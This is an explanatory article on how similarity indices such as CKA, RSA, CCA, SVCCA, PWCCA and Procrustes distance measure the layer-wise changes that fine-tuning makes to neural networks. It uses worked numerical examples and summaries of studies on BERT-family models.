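# How reliable are CKA, SVCCA and other similarity indices for measuring what fine-tuning changes?

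## What is compared when a layer is measured before and after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a neural network that has already been trained on a broad collection of text or images, a stage called pretraining. It usually uses far less data and has a narrower purpose, such as holding a conversation, sorting film reviews or reading chest X-rays. The network before fine-tuning is the base model, and the network after it is the tuned model. Current language models often go through several rounds of fine-tuning, so the researcher has to choose which pair of models to compare. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) follows one language model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through three successive checkpoints (saved copies): after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement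 learning on problems with checkable solutions.

Researchers look at the layers of the base and fine-tuned models to find out where in the network fine-tuning made changes, and whether the tuned model still relies on what the base model had learned. Comparing the models' answers shows only how fine-tuning changed behaviour.

### From a layer to a table of numbers

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is called a dimension or a neuron. The base version of BERT, a 2018 language model used throughout this research, has 12 layers with 768 dimensions each.

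To measure a layer, a researcher runs n inputs through the network and records the layer's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per dimension. If the layer has p dimensions, the table is an n × p matrix X, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls the layer's representation. Each row holds everything the layer computes for one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all n inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines what a neuron represents as this column, because a record of its responses to every possible input would be infinite. A language model computes separate activations for every token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher must also choose whether a row stands for a single token or for an average over a whole text.

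Running the same inputs through the tuned model gives a second matrix Y for the same layer, with the same shape and row order. A similarity index turns X and Y into one number.

### A layer small enough to work by hand

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and a researcher feeds it four inputs.

| Input | Raw activations | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 5 | 2, 2 |
| B | 3, 1 | −2, −2 |
| C | 6, 2 | 1, −1 |
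| D | 4, 4 | −1, 1 |

Centring subtracts each column's average, here 5 and 3, leaving only the differences between inputs. The variance of a column is the average of its squared centred values, which is 2.5 for both columns.

Two diagonal directions describe how these inputs differ better than the columns do. Plotted as points, A and B lie far apart on the rising diagonal, while C and D lie closer together on the falling one. These diagonals are the principal components, the directions in activation space ranked by how much of the variance lies along them. The variance is 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one, so the first principal component accounts for 80% of the total. Singular values give the same ranking in different units. Each is the square root of the sum of the four inputs' squared positions along a direction, which gives 4 and 2 here.

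The Gram matrix contains the inner product of every pair of inputs and has no rows or columns for the dimensions. An inner product is calculated by multiplying the two inputs' entries position by position and adding the results. For A and B, it is 2 × (−2) + 2 × (−2) = −8.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

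A large positive entry means that the layer places two inputs in the same direction from the average, and a negative entry means that it places them in opposite directions. Several of the indices use tables of this kind. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) describes first comparing the inputs with each other inside each model, then comparing the two resulting tables. It names centered kernel alignment (CKA) as the usual choice in deep learning and representational similarity analysis (RSA) as the usual choice in neuroscience. Both give their highest score, 1, to tables that match perfectly.

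### Why anyone wants one number

A thousand inputs to BERT produce about nine million activations across its 12 layers, and as many again after fine-tuning, which is too many to inspect directly. A similarity index reduces them to one score per layer, giving a curve with 12 points that can be plotted on the same axes as curves from other models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) plots CKA against relative depth for four models of different depths and finds the largest changes in the later layers.

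Similarity indices are probably most often used to locate where fine-tuning changed a model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) computes CKA at each layer over 150 prompts and finds the largest divergence at the third-to-last layer. It calls that layer only a candidate for where the change happened, because the evidence is correlational. Other work uses the indices to measure how much a model changed. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares successive checkpoints with the pretrained model and treats falling CKA as drift away from pretraining.

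The most ambitious claim is that fine-tuning preserved pretrained features. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) takes a high CKA in the first layer as a sign that "foundational features are preserved". That conclusion follows only if losing those features would have lowered the score.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, used a better design for this because they also trained networks from scratch for comparison. On chest X-rays, the first layer of their tuned image model had a CKA of 0.62 with its base and 0.004 with a network trained from scratch. They argued that tuned models reuse the base's features. In the last block of layers, however, the tuned model's CKA was 0.05 with its base and 0.08 with the scratch-trained network. These numbers support reuse in the early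 layers but not in the last block.

### Two models with a common starting point

The indices were developed for a different problem from measuring fine-tuning. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which brought CKA into wide use, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues asked, among other things, whether networks with the same architecture learn similar representations when training starts from different random weights. Neuron 17 in one such network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, because reordering a layer's neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang and colleagues searched for matches between separately trained networks and found that almost no single neuron, or small set of neurons, had a counterpart.

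Two networks can have similar representations even when their individual neurons behave differently. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on a toy problem from different random starts and plotted the most active neurons of each. The plots looked unrelated. But after their method found the directions of greatest variance in each network and aligned them, the two sets of curves were nearly identical except for sign.

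An index used for this comparison has to give the same score regardless of the order of the neurons. CKA, Procrustes distance and the common forms of RSA also give the same score when all the activations are rotated together, which makes them invariant to rotation. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the usual reason for wanting this invariance. Researchers often care about distances and angles between inputs, and requiring units to match one to one would exaggerate the difference between networks whose geometry agrees. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations yields the same range of outcomes as training on the originals, so the rotation a network ends up with is a matter of chance.

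The argument from random initialisation does not apply to a fine-tuned model, because its training starts from the base model's weights. At the first step, dimension 17 of a layer is therefore the same dimension in both models, with the same connections to the layers above.

The best evidence on how much of this correspondence remains after fine-tuning comes from *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023). The experiment connected the early layers of one fine-tuned BERT model to the later layers of another, with no adapter. If fine-tuning had scrambled the coordinates, the spliced model should have failed. Splices in the early layers lost almost no accuracy. Beyond about three quarters of the depth, this was true only when the two models generalised in the same way.

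Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar division with a different method. They interpolated linearly between the weights of pairs of fine-tuned BERT models and measured the error along the way. The error rose when the two models belonged to different clusters, but not when they belonged to the same one.

Both experiments compare tuned models with each other, not with their base, so the inference is indirect. But the models' common coordinate system most likely came from the base they all started from. The correspondence looks weakest in the last layers, where the curves also tend to show the most change.

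When the coordinates correspond, simpler measures are available, such as the angle between an input's row in X and its row in Y (cosine similarity) or the straight-line distance between them (Euclidean distance). The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists a measure that rotates one representation onto the other before taking cosines, but the rotation is optional when comparing a base model with its tuned version. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) skips it and reports cosines that are near 1.0 in the first layers of BERT and fall towards the top. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the same unrotated comparison between two versions of a robot-control model and concludes that fine-tuning reshaped the final third of the layers. One can also keep the whole difference between the two rows instead of reducing it to a number. *Verbalizing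 Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this and tries to describe the differences in words.

### What an index loses by ignoring rotations and shifts

If fine-tuning rotated the whole layer by 90 degrees in the four-input example, the centred activations of A would go from (2, 2) to (−2, 2), and those of C from (1, −1) to (1, 1). Each input's new activations would have a cosine of 0 with its old ones, and A would have moved a distance of 4. The Gram matrix would not change, so an index computed from it would give a perfect score. A CKA of 1 means that the representation is unchanged apart from rotation or reflection, uniform rescaling and a constant shift. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* explains it as meaning that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged, which is too strong.

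Whether the quarter turn matters depends on the next layer. If that layer uses only the first dimension, its input for A changes from 2 to −2, and the outputs change accordingly. But if fine-tuning also turned the next layer's weights to match, the two changes cancel and the model behaves exactly as before.

A short fine-tuning run seems unlikely to rotate a whole layer by a quarter turn. Small rotations are more plausible, and they have the same effect. In simulations for *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), small rotations significantly lowered a score that depends on the axes, while RSA similarity to the original stayed high for all the rotated versions. The axes also seem to carry information in real networks. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activations and measured how well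 its neurons matched those of another. Across diverse architectures and training sets, the original axes were aligned at above-chance levels. This is in slight tension with the near-absence of matching neurons that Wang and colleagues reported, although above-chance alignment can still be far from a match. If separately trained networks share axes to some degree, a base model and its fine-tuned version should share them much more.

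Centring also removes the average difference between the two models' activations, and there is direct evidence that this difference can matter. The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and subtracts the base model's middle-layer activations from the tuned model's at each of the first five tokens. It then averages the differences at each position over all the samples. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, translating the average difference into tokens produced words such as "Culinary" for a model tuned on false facts about baking cakes. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

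If the rows of X and Y are activations at one token position, the average difference between them is a constant shift. Centring removes exactly that shift, so no index computed afterwards can measure it. (A cosine between activations averaged over inputs has the opposite problem, since it depends only on the averages.) The shift may be specific to narrow fine-tuning, since mixing ordinary pretraining data into the tuning set mostly removed it.

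### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) borrows the terms sensitivity and specificity from statistics. An index has sensitivity if it responds to changes that affect what the network does, and specificity if it does not respond to changes that have no such effect. The quarter turn changes what the network does if the next layer is fixed, so a CKA of 1 is then a failure of sensitivity. When the next layer is turned to match, the network behaves as before, and a cosine of 0 is a failure of specificity.

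Testing an index this way requires an independent measure of which changes matter. One measure Ding and colleagues used was probing accuracy, which is how well a simple classifier performs a task given only the layer's activations. From a collection of representations, they picked a reference, usually the most accurate one. They then computed every other representation's difference in accuracy from the reference and its distance from the reference according to the index. A good index should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy differences do.

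The cause of a change is a risky basis for deciding whether an index should ignore it. An index that ignored everything due to the random seed of a training run, treating it as noise, would have missed a difference in behavior among the BERT models in the two experiments above. These models had the same base and training set and differed only in their seeds, which set the initial weights of the classifier on top and the order of the examples. They did about equally well on the standard test, but on sentence pairs built so that shared words suggest the wrong answer, some did fairly well and others failed badly.

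Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone explains the difference. But two models with the same outputs may still have quite different representations, so a low similarity score between them can be accurate.

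## How do CKA, CCA, Procrustes distance and RSA each arrive at a score?

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most similarity indices into two groups. Indices in the first group, which includes CKA and RSA, compare the two models' input-by-input tables. Those in the second, which includes CCA and Procrustes distance, look for a mapping between the two models' dimensions, then measure how well the mapped activations agree.

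To see how the indices differ, suppose a layer has three dimensions and a researcher feeds it eight inputs. In the base model, the inputs land at the corners of a box centred on their average, with sides of 7.07, 1.41 and 0.71 along the three dimensions. Each input lies half a side from the centre along each dimension, so the squared entries in the first column of the activation matrix add up to 8 × 3.536² ≈ 100, and the column's singular value is 10. The other two columns have singular values of 2 and 1. Because the columns are uncorrelated, they are also the principal components, and they account for 100, 4 and 1 parts of a total variance of 105.

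Fine-tuning then shrinks the middle side of the box to zero, so the singular values become 10, 0 and 1. The layer has lost a direction that held 4/105 of its variance, or 3.8%, and any later layer that relied on that direction can no longer use it.

### CKA: two Gram matrices

Linear CKA computes the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ from the centred representations X and Y. It then multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is large when pairs of inputs that point in similar directions in one model also do so in the other.

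Kornblith and colleagues point out that this sum also equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX (‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm). Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of one column of Y with one column of X, so comparing the two models input by input gives the same number as comparing them dimension by dimension.

Dividing the sum by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. Its general form is

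HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where H is the matrix that does the centring and tr adds up the diagonal. HSIC grows whenever either model's activations grow, so it cannot serve as a similarity score by itself. CKA removes the dependence on size by dividing by each table's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

For linear CKA this becomes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

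Cristianini and colleagues, and later Cortes and colleagues, developed this kind of alignment for choosing and learning kernels. The linear version is older, since it is equivalent to the RV coefficient of 1976 and Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. Kornblith and colleagues adopted it for neural networks partly because CCA doesn't give a meaningful score when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs.

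In the example, YᵀX has 10 × 10 = 100, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squares of these entries add up to 10,001. XᵀX has 100, 4 and 1 on its diagonal and a norm of √10,017, while YᵀY has 100, 0 and 1 on its diagonal and a norm of √10,001.

CKA = 10,001 / √(10,017 × 10,001) = 0.9992

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between two Gram matrices. Here the angle is about 2.3 degrees.

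A kernel is a rule for scoring how alike two inputs are, and the inner product is the simplest one. The main alternative is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. RBF CKA puts these values into K and L and then uses the general formula above. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. They found that linear and RBF CKA agreed in most of their experiments, and made linear CKA their default.

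The bandwidth can still change an RBF score considerably, so a score reported without it is hard to interpret. With σ at 0.8 of the median distance, the flattened box scores 0.999, the same as with linear CKA. At 0.2, it scores 0.945. The narrow kernel assigns almost zero to every pair of points at opposite ends of the long side, so the short sides account for more of the variation in the table.

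### RSA: two tables of distances

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed RSA in 2008 to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces RSA to earlier work in psychology and philosophy. RSA appeals to neuroscientists because a table of distances between n inputs is n × n for both a brain region and a network, even though the two have different numbers of units.

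RSA, as the benchmark *ReSi* (2024) describes it, requires the researcher to choose two functions. The first compares a model's activations for two inputs, and its values for all pairs of inputs fill a table. For n inputs, the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal form one list per model, and the second function compares the two models' lists. Common choices for the first function are Euclidean distance, squared or not, and correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two inputs' activations. *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models* uses correlation distance for models of the body's sense of its own position. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives Spearman's rank correlation as the traditional choice for the second function.

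The box has 28 pairs of corners. They fall into seven groups of four, according to which sides separate the two corners.

| Sides separating the pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 2 | 0 |
| Middle and short | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Long | 50 | 50 |
| Long and short | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Long and middle | 52 | 50 |
| All three | 52.5 | 50.5 |

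Pearson's correlation between the two lists of squared distances is 0.999. Spearman's, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.84. Before fine-tuning, pairs separated along the long and middle sides were farther apart than pairs separated along the long and short sides. Fine-tuning reversed this order. The change is tiny compared with 50, but it lowers Spearman's correlation as much as a larger change that produced the same order would.

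The box's regular shape exaggerates the gap. Inputs spread unevenly along the long side would mostly keep their order whatever happened to the middle side. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that replacing Pearson with Spearman barely changed the scores on brain recordings, with a correlation of 0.99 across brain regions. Replacing Pearson-based RSA with CKA changed them more (a correlation of 0.91), which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

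RSA and CKA look like different methods, one built on distances and the other on inner products. Williams shows that this difference is superficial. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so centring the table to make every row and column average zero removes both. This leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. Multiplying both tables by the same factor does not change the cosine between them, so RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centred and compared by cosine, is exactly linear CKA. For the box, it again gives 0.9992. A similar argument links RBF CKA to a form of RSA in which large distances level off.

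Most RSA work omits the centring, and RSA and CKA can then give different scores. Take three inputs that one model places at 1, 0 and −1 along a line and another model places at 1, −2 and 1. The two columns of positions have an inner product of zero, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4 in one model and 9, 9 and 0 in the other, and their cosine is 18/54, or 1/3. According to Williams, the uncentred score cannot fall below 1/3 for any three points in a plane. Distances are never negative, so two tables of them always score as somewhat similar by cosine. Pearson's correlation subtracts each table's overall average instead of centring its rows and columns, and it gives −1 for the same two tables.

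Williams leaves open whether centring is always the better choice, and his proof does not cover Spearman's correlation. "RSA" in a methods section could therefore mean something identical to CKA or noticeably different, depending on the dissimilarity measure, the method used to compare the dissimilarity matrices, and the centring.

### CCA: matched directions

CCA goes back to the statistician Harold Hotelling, who published it in 1936. It searches for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair, subject to the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same model, and continues until the smaller representation runs out of directions. The usual summary is the mean of the p correlations,

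mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

and some work averages their squares instead.

In practice nobody searches. The standard method first whitens each representation, which means rotating and rescaling it until its directions are uncorrelated and all have the same length:

Qₓ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

and likewise for Y. The singular values of QₓᵀQᵧ are the correlations ρᵢ. Whitening discards the singular values of X and Y, so after this step a direction with 95% of the variance and a direction with 1% look alike.

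Raghu and colleagues, who brought CCA to the comparison of deep networks, accepted this loss because the next layer's weights could undo any invertible linear transformation A by applying A⁻¹, just as they could cancel a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues answer that such transformations do affect training, because gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first. They also found that separately trained networks develop similar large principal components, which suggests that scale carries information. Fine-tuning gives another reason to doubt that the next layer will compensate, because its weights start from their base values and a short run may not bring them close to undoing A.

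In the flattened box, the long and short directions each correlate perfectly with a direction in the tuned model, and the middle direction correlates with none. The correlations are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67. If fine-tuning had shrunk the middle singular value to 0.01 instead of zero, the mean would have been 1, because making a direction two hundred times smaller doesn't change its correlation with the original. Actual activations rarely lose a direction completely, but they have many faint directions, and CCA gives each of them the same weight as a strong one.

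### SVCCA and PWCCA: attempts to discount noise

Raghu and colleagues also saw this as a problem because they regarded many low-variance directions in a network as mostly noise. In one image classifier, the top 25 directions from their method gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 dimensions of a layer. SVCCA therefore applies singular value decomposition to each representation, keeps enough of the largest directions to explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those directions.

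In the example's base model, the long direction explains 100/105 of the variance, or 95.2%, and adding the middle one brings the total to 104/105, or 99.05%, so SVCCA's cut keeps those two and drops the short one. In the tuned model, the long direction alone explains 100/101, or 99.01%, so SVCCA keeps only that one. CCA then compares two directions with one and finds a single correlation of 1.

The final score depends on the divisor. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) divides by the size of the smaller of the two retained sets, as does the formula in Kornblith and colleagues. That gives 1/1 = 1, a perfect score even though a layer has lost a direction. Raghu and colleagues describe the divisor as the size of the smaller layer, which, read literally, is 3 and would give a score of 0.33.

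A hard threshold also means that a small change in the data can change the score sharply. If the tuned model's largest singular value were 1% smaller, 9.9 instead of 10, the long direction would explain 98.99% of the variance, just below the 99% threshold, and SVCCA would also keep the short direction. It would then compare the base model's long and middle directions with the tuned model's long and short ones. The correlations would be 1 and 0, and the score would fall from 1 to 0.5.

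Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed weighting the directions instead of cutting them off. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training. Many of the correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. Directions that had stabilised early stayed stable, while the rest went on drifting, and the paper treats the drifting ones as probable noise. PWCCA gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the original activations its direction accounts for:

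PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th matched direction in X, written as a unit-length column, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. In a synthetic test that mixed shared signal with unshared noise, the weighted mean stayed largely steady as the number of noise dimensions grew, whereas the plain mean fell.

CCA doesn't fully determine the matched directions for the box, because two of the correlations are tied at 1, so we take the directions to lie along the box's sides. Computing the weights αᵢ from the base model gives 10, 2 and 1, for a score of (10 + 0 + 1)/13 = 0.85. Computing them from the tuned model gives 10, 0 and 1, for a score of 11/11 = 1.

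Morcos and colleagues mention the asymmetry in a footnote, but it matters for fine-tuning because the choice of weights determines what the score measures. Weights from the base model measure how much of its representation remains after fine-tuning, so erasing a direction lowers only the base-weighted score. Adding a new direction lowers only the tuned-weighted score, which measures how much of the tuned model's representation was already in the base model. Kornblith and colleagues used both weightings together when they tested PWCCA. For the box, the average of the two scores is 0.92.

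The absolute values in αᵢ also make the score depend on how the activations are oriented. Rotating the base activations by 45 degrees in the plane of the long and short directions changes the weights to 14.14, 2 and 1.41 and raises the base-weighted score from 0.85 to 0.89, even though the geometry of the inputs is unchanged. Squaring the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence and turns PWCCA into linear regression, as Kornblith and colleagues prove. The score is then the share of the base model's variance that the tuned activations can predict, here 101/105, or 0.96.

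### Procrustes distance: one rotation

Procrustes distance allows much less freedom in the mapping than CCA does. It rotates or reflects one representation as a whole to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures what remains:

d² = min over Q of ‖Y − XQ‖², where QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q rules out stretching. Multiplying out the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ), and only the last term depends on the rotation. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, and the trace then equals the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. This sum is the nuclear norm, written N(XᵀY) here. So

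d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2N(XᵀY)

Ding and colleagues first divide each centred representation by its Frobenius norm, so both have norm 1. The squared Procrustes distance is then 2 − 2N(XᵀY), which ranges from 0 to 2.

In the example, XᵀY has singular values 100, 1 and 0, which sum to 101. Without the division, d² = 105 + 101 − 202 = 4, the squared length of the missing direction. With the division, N = 101/√(105 × 101) = 0.981 and d² = 0.038.

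Some papers turn the distance into a similarity. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* divides the squared residual by the combined variance of the two representations and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 4/206 = 0.98 for the box, so the same comparison can appear as 0.038 in one paper and 0.98 in another.

Procrustes is a classical method that deep learning researchers took up late. Kornblith and colleagues put it in an appendix, noting that Smith and colleagues had used it in 2017 to align word embeddings from different languages. Ding and colleagues revived it as an overlooked baseline. Williams and colleagues came to it from statistical shape analysis and valued it because it is a proper metric. In particular, the unsquared distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to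 B plus the distance from B to C.

That property is useful when a model goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, because the total distance can't exceed the sum of the distances for each round. The common dissimilarity 1 − CKA lacks this property. Suppose two rounds each turn a layer's centred Gram matrix by 30 degrees in the same direction. Each round has a dissimilarity of 0.13, but the two together have 0.50. Taking the arccosine of the score fixes this by giving the angles themselves, which are 30 degrees for each round and 60 degrees for the two together. Williams and colleagues apply the same fix to mean CCA.

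The two groups of indices also overlap. Williams cites a proof by Harvey and colleagues that Procrustes distance is equivalent, after a simple transformation, to Bures similarity, an index that works on tables of inputs.

### What each index leaves out

An index can also be invariant to transformations other than rotation. Klabunde and colleagues describe how these transformations nest. Reordering the dimensions is a special case of rotation and reflection, and these are special cases of invertible linear maps, which may also stretch and shear. Reordering leaves the score of every index unchanged, but the indices differ in which of the other transformations do so.

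| Index | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Constant shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RBF CKA | Yes | If σ follows the median distance | Yes | No |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA, correlation distance | No | Yes | No | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it keeps the same directions |
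| PWCCA | Only on the unweighted side | Yes | Yes | Only on the unweighted side |
| Procrustes, unit norm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

RSA with correlation distance differs from the other forms of RSA because it subtracts each input's average over the dimensions. That average changes when the axes rotate or when the same vector is added to every input's representation.

Kornblith and colleagues show that any index that ignores rotations, reflections and the separate rescaling of individual dimensions must ignore every invertible linear map, as CCA does. This is because every such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each dimension, followed by another rotation or reflection.

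### How much each direction counts

The numbers for the box follow a general pattern. Suppose fine-tuning changes only how strongly a layer expresses each direction, and not the pattern of responses across inputs that belongs to that direction. In terms of the singular value decomposition, X and Y share their left singular vectors and differ only in their singular values, which are s₁, s₂, … before fine-tuning and t₁, t₂, … after. Each formula then simplifies to one line.

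- **CCA:** every ρᵢ is 1 as long as sᵢ and tᵢ are both above zero.
- **Procrustes:** N = Σ sᵢtᵢ / √(Σ sᵢ² × Σ tᵢ²), and d² = 2 − 2N.
- **CKA:** the score is Σ sᵢ²tᵢ² / √(Σ sᵢ⁴ × Σ tᵢ⁴).

The Procrustes term is the cosine between the two lists of singular values, and CKA is the cosine between the lists of their squares. CCA doesn't use the singular values and counts only the directions that remain.

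In the example's base model, CCA counts the long direction as one of three. That direction makes up 100 of 105 parts, or about 95%, of the sum Procrustes uses. Squaring raises its share to 10,000 of 10,017 parts, or 99.8%, of the sum CKA uses, so the other two directions contribute almost nothing to that sum.

| Singular values after fine-tuning (10, 2, 1 before) | Mean CCA | Squared Procrustes distance | CKA |
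|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1 (largest erased) | 0.67 | 1.56 | 0.04 |
| 10, 0, 1 (middle erased) | 0.67 | 0.038 | 0.999 |
| 10, 2, 0 (smallest erased) | 0.67 | 0.010 | 0.99995 |
| 10, 0.01, 1 (middle shrunk) | 1 | 0.038 | 0.999 |
| 10, 2, 10 (smallest amplified) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

Mean CCA is the same whichever direction is erased. For Procrustes, erasing a direction with a small share f of the variance gives a squared distance of about f, so erasing 3.8% of the variance gave 0.038. CKA drops by about half of the direction's share of the summed squared variances. Here that is half of 16/10,017, or 0.0008, so CKA still rounds to 1.00 at two decimals.

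The common remark that CKA misses small directions is true only of directions that are small in both models. In the last row, fine-tuning amplifies a small direction until it is about as large as the largest one, and CKA falls to 0.71 while CCA stays at 1.

Fine-tuning will usually change the response patterns as well. Kornblith and colleagues' general formula for CKA compares every direction in one model with every direction in the other. Each pair contributes the squared cosine between its two response patterns, multiplied by both variances. The mean of the squared canonical correlations is the same sum without the variances. So when the dominant pattern changes, CKA can be more sensitive than mean CCA or Procrustes distance. In a layer with a single direction whose response pattern turns by 30 degrees, CKA is cos² 30°, or 0.75, while mean CCA is 0.87 and the squared Procrustes distance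 is 0.27.

Researchers can also choose a weighting between these extremes. One regularised form of CCA multiplies each direction's contribution by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the direction's variance and κ is a constant that the researcher sets. With κ at zero, every direction counts equally, as in CCA. As κ grows, the factor becomes proportional to λ, and with suitable normalisation the score approaches CKA. Williams and colleagues describe a different adjustable measure, which uses partial whitening to move between CCA and Procrustes. Kornblith and colleagues were unenthusiastic about regularised CCA for exploratory work, because the researcher has to choose κ and it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. But CKA, CCA and Procrustes each fix a weighting too, and their formulas don't account for how much a direction matters to the model's behaviour.

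## What have these indices reported about fine-tuned models?

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, an early study by Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), compared BERT with other language models of the period, including GPT-2 and XLNet. They applied indices including SVCCA, PWCCA and linear CKA to sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated text, with one row per word. They found that fine-tuning moved the higher layers further from the pretrained model than the lower ones. The attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others, also changed more in the higher layers.

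Wu and colleagues also compared individual neurons. For each neuron in a layer, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another layer, averaged these values, and subtracted the layer's average SVCCA score. This difference is high when individual neurons match across layers and low when the layers match only as wholes. In pretrained models, it mostly rose with depth. Fine-tuning lowered it in the high layers, which Wu and colleagues took to mean that information had become less concentrated in single neurons.

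*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) used RSA on models tuned for textual inference and question answering, and also found the differences mainly in the top layers. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports a similar pattern, but concludes that even the higher layers remain close to the originals, because the correlation between original and fine-tuned representations stayed above 0.5 there. That conclusion seems generous, since a correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the variance unexplained.

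### Two blocks of layers in RoBERTa and ALBERT

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, extended the comparison from matching layers to every pair of layers. They fine-tuned three successors of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language tasks, for up to 10,000 steps each, and computed linear CKA on each task's validation examples. They represented each example by the activations of one token, the start-of-text marker, whose final activations feed the classifier.

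Their example is a 24-layer ALBERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the base model, neighbouring layers had similar representations, and similarity declined gradually as layers got further apart. In the fine-tuned model, the map of CKA scores split into two blocks. Roughly the first 10 layers resembled each other, as did the last 14, but there was little similarity between the two groups.

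The tuned model's early layers stayed similar to the base model's, but its later layers had a low CKA with every layer of the base. Comparing only matching layers could not have ruled out that fine-tuning had just made the model reach the same representations as the base a few layers sooner, in which case layer 18 of the tuned model might have matched layer 22 of the base.

Phang and colleagues then compared two ALBERT models tuned on the same task with different random restarts. The later layers of one model resembled those of the other, so the change was repeatable and not random drift. However, they attribute this agreement to a likely cause, which is that both runs began from the same pretrained weights.

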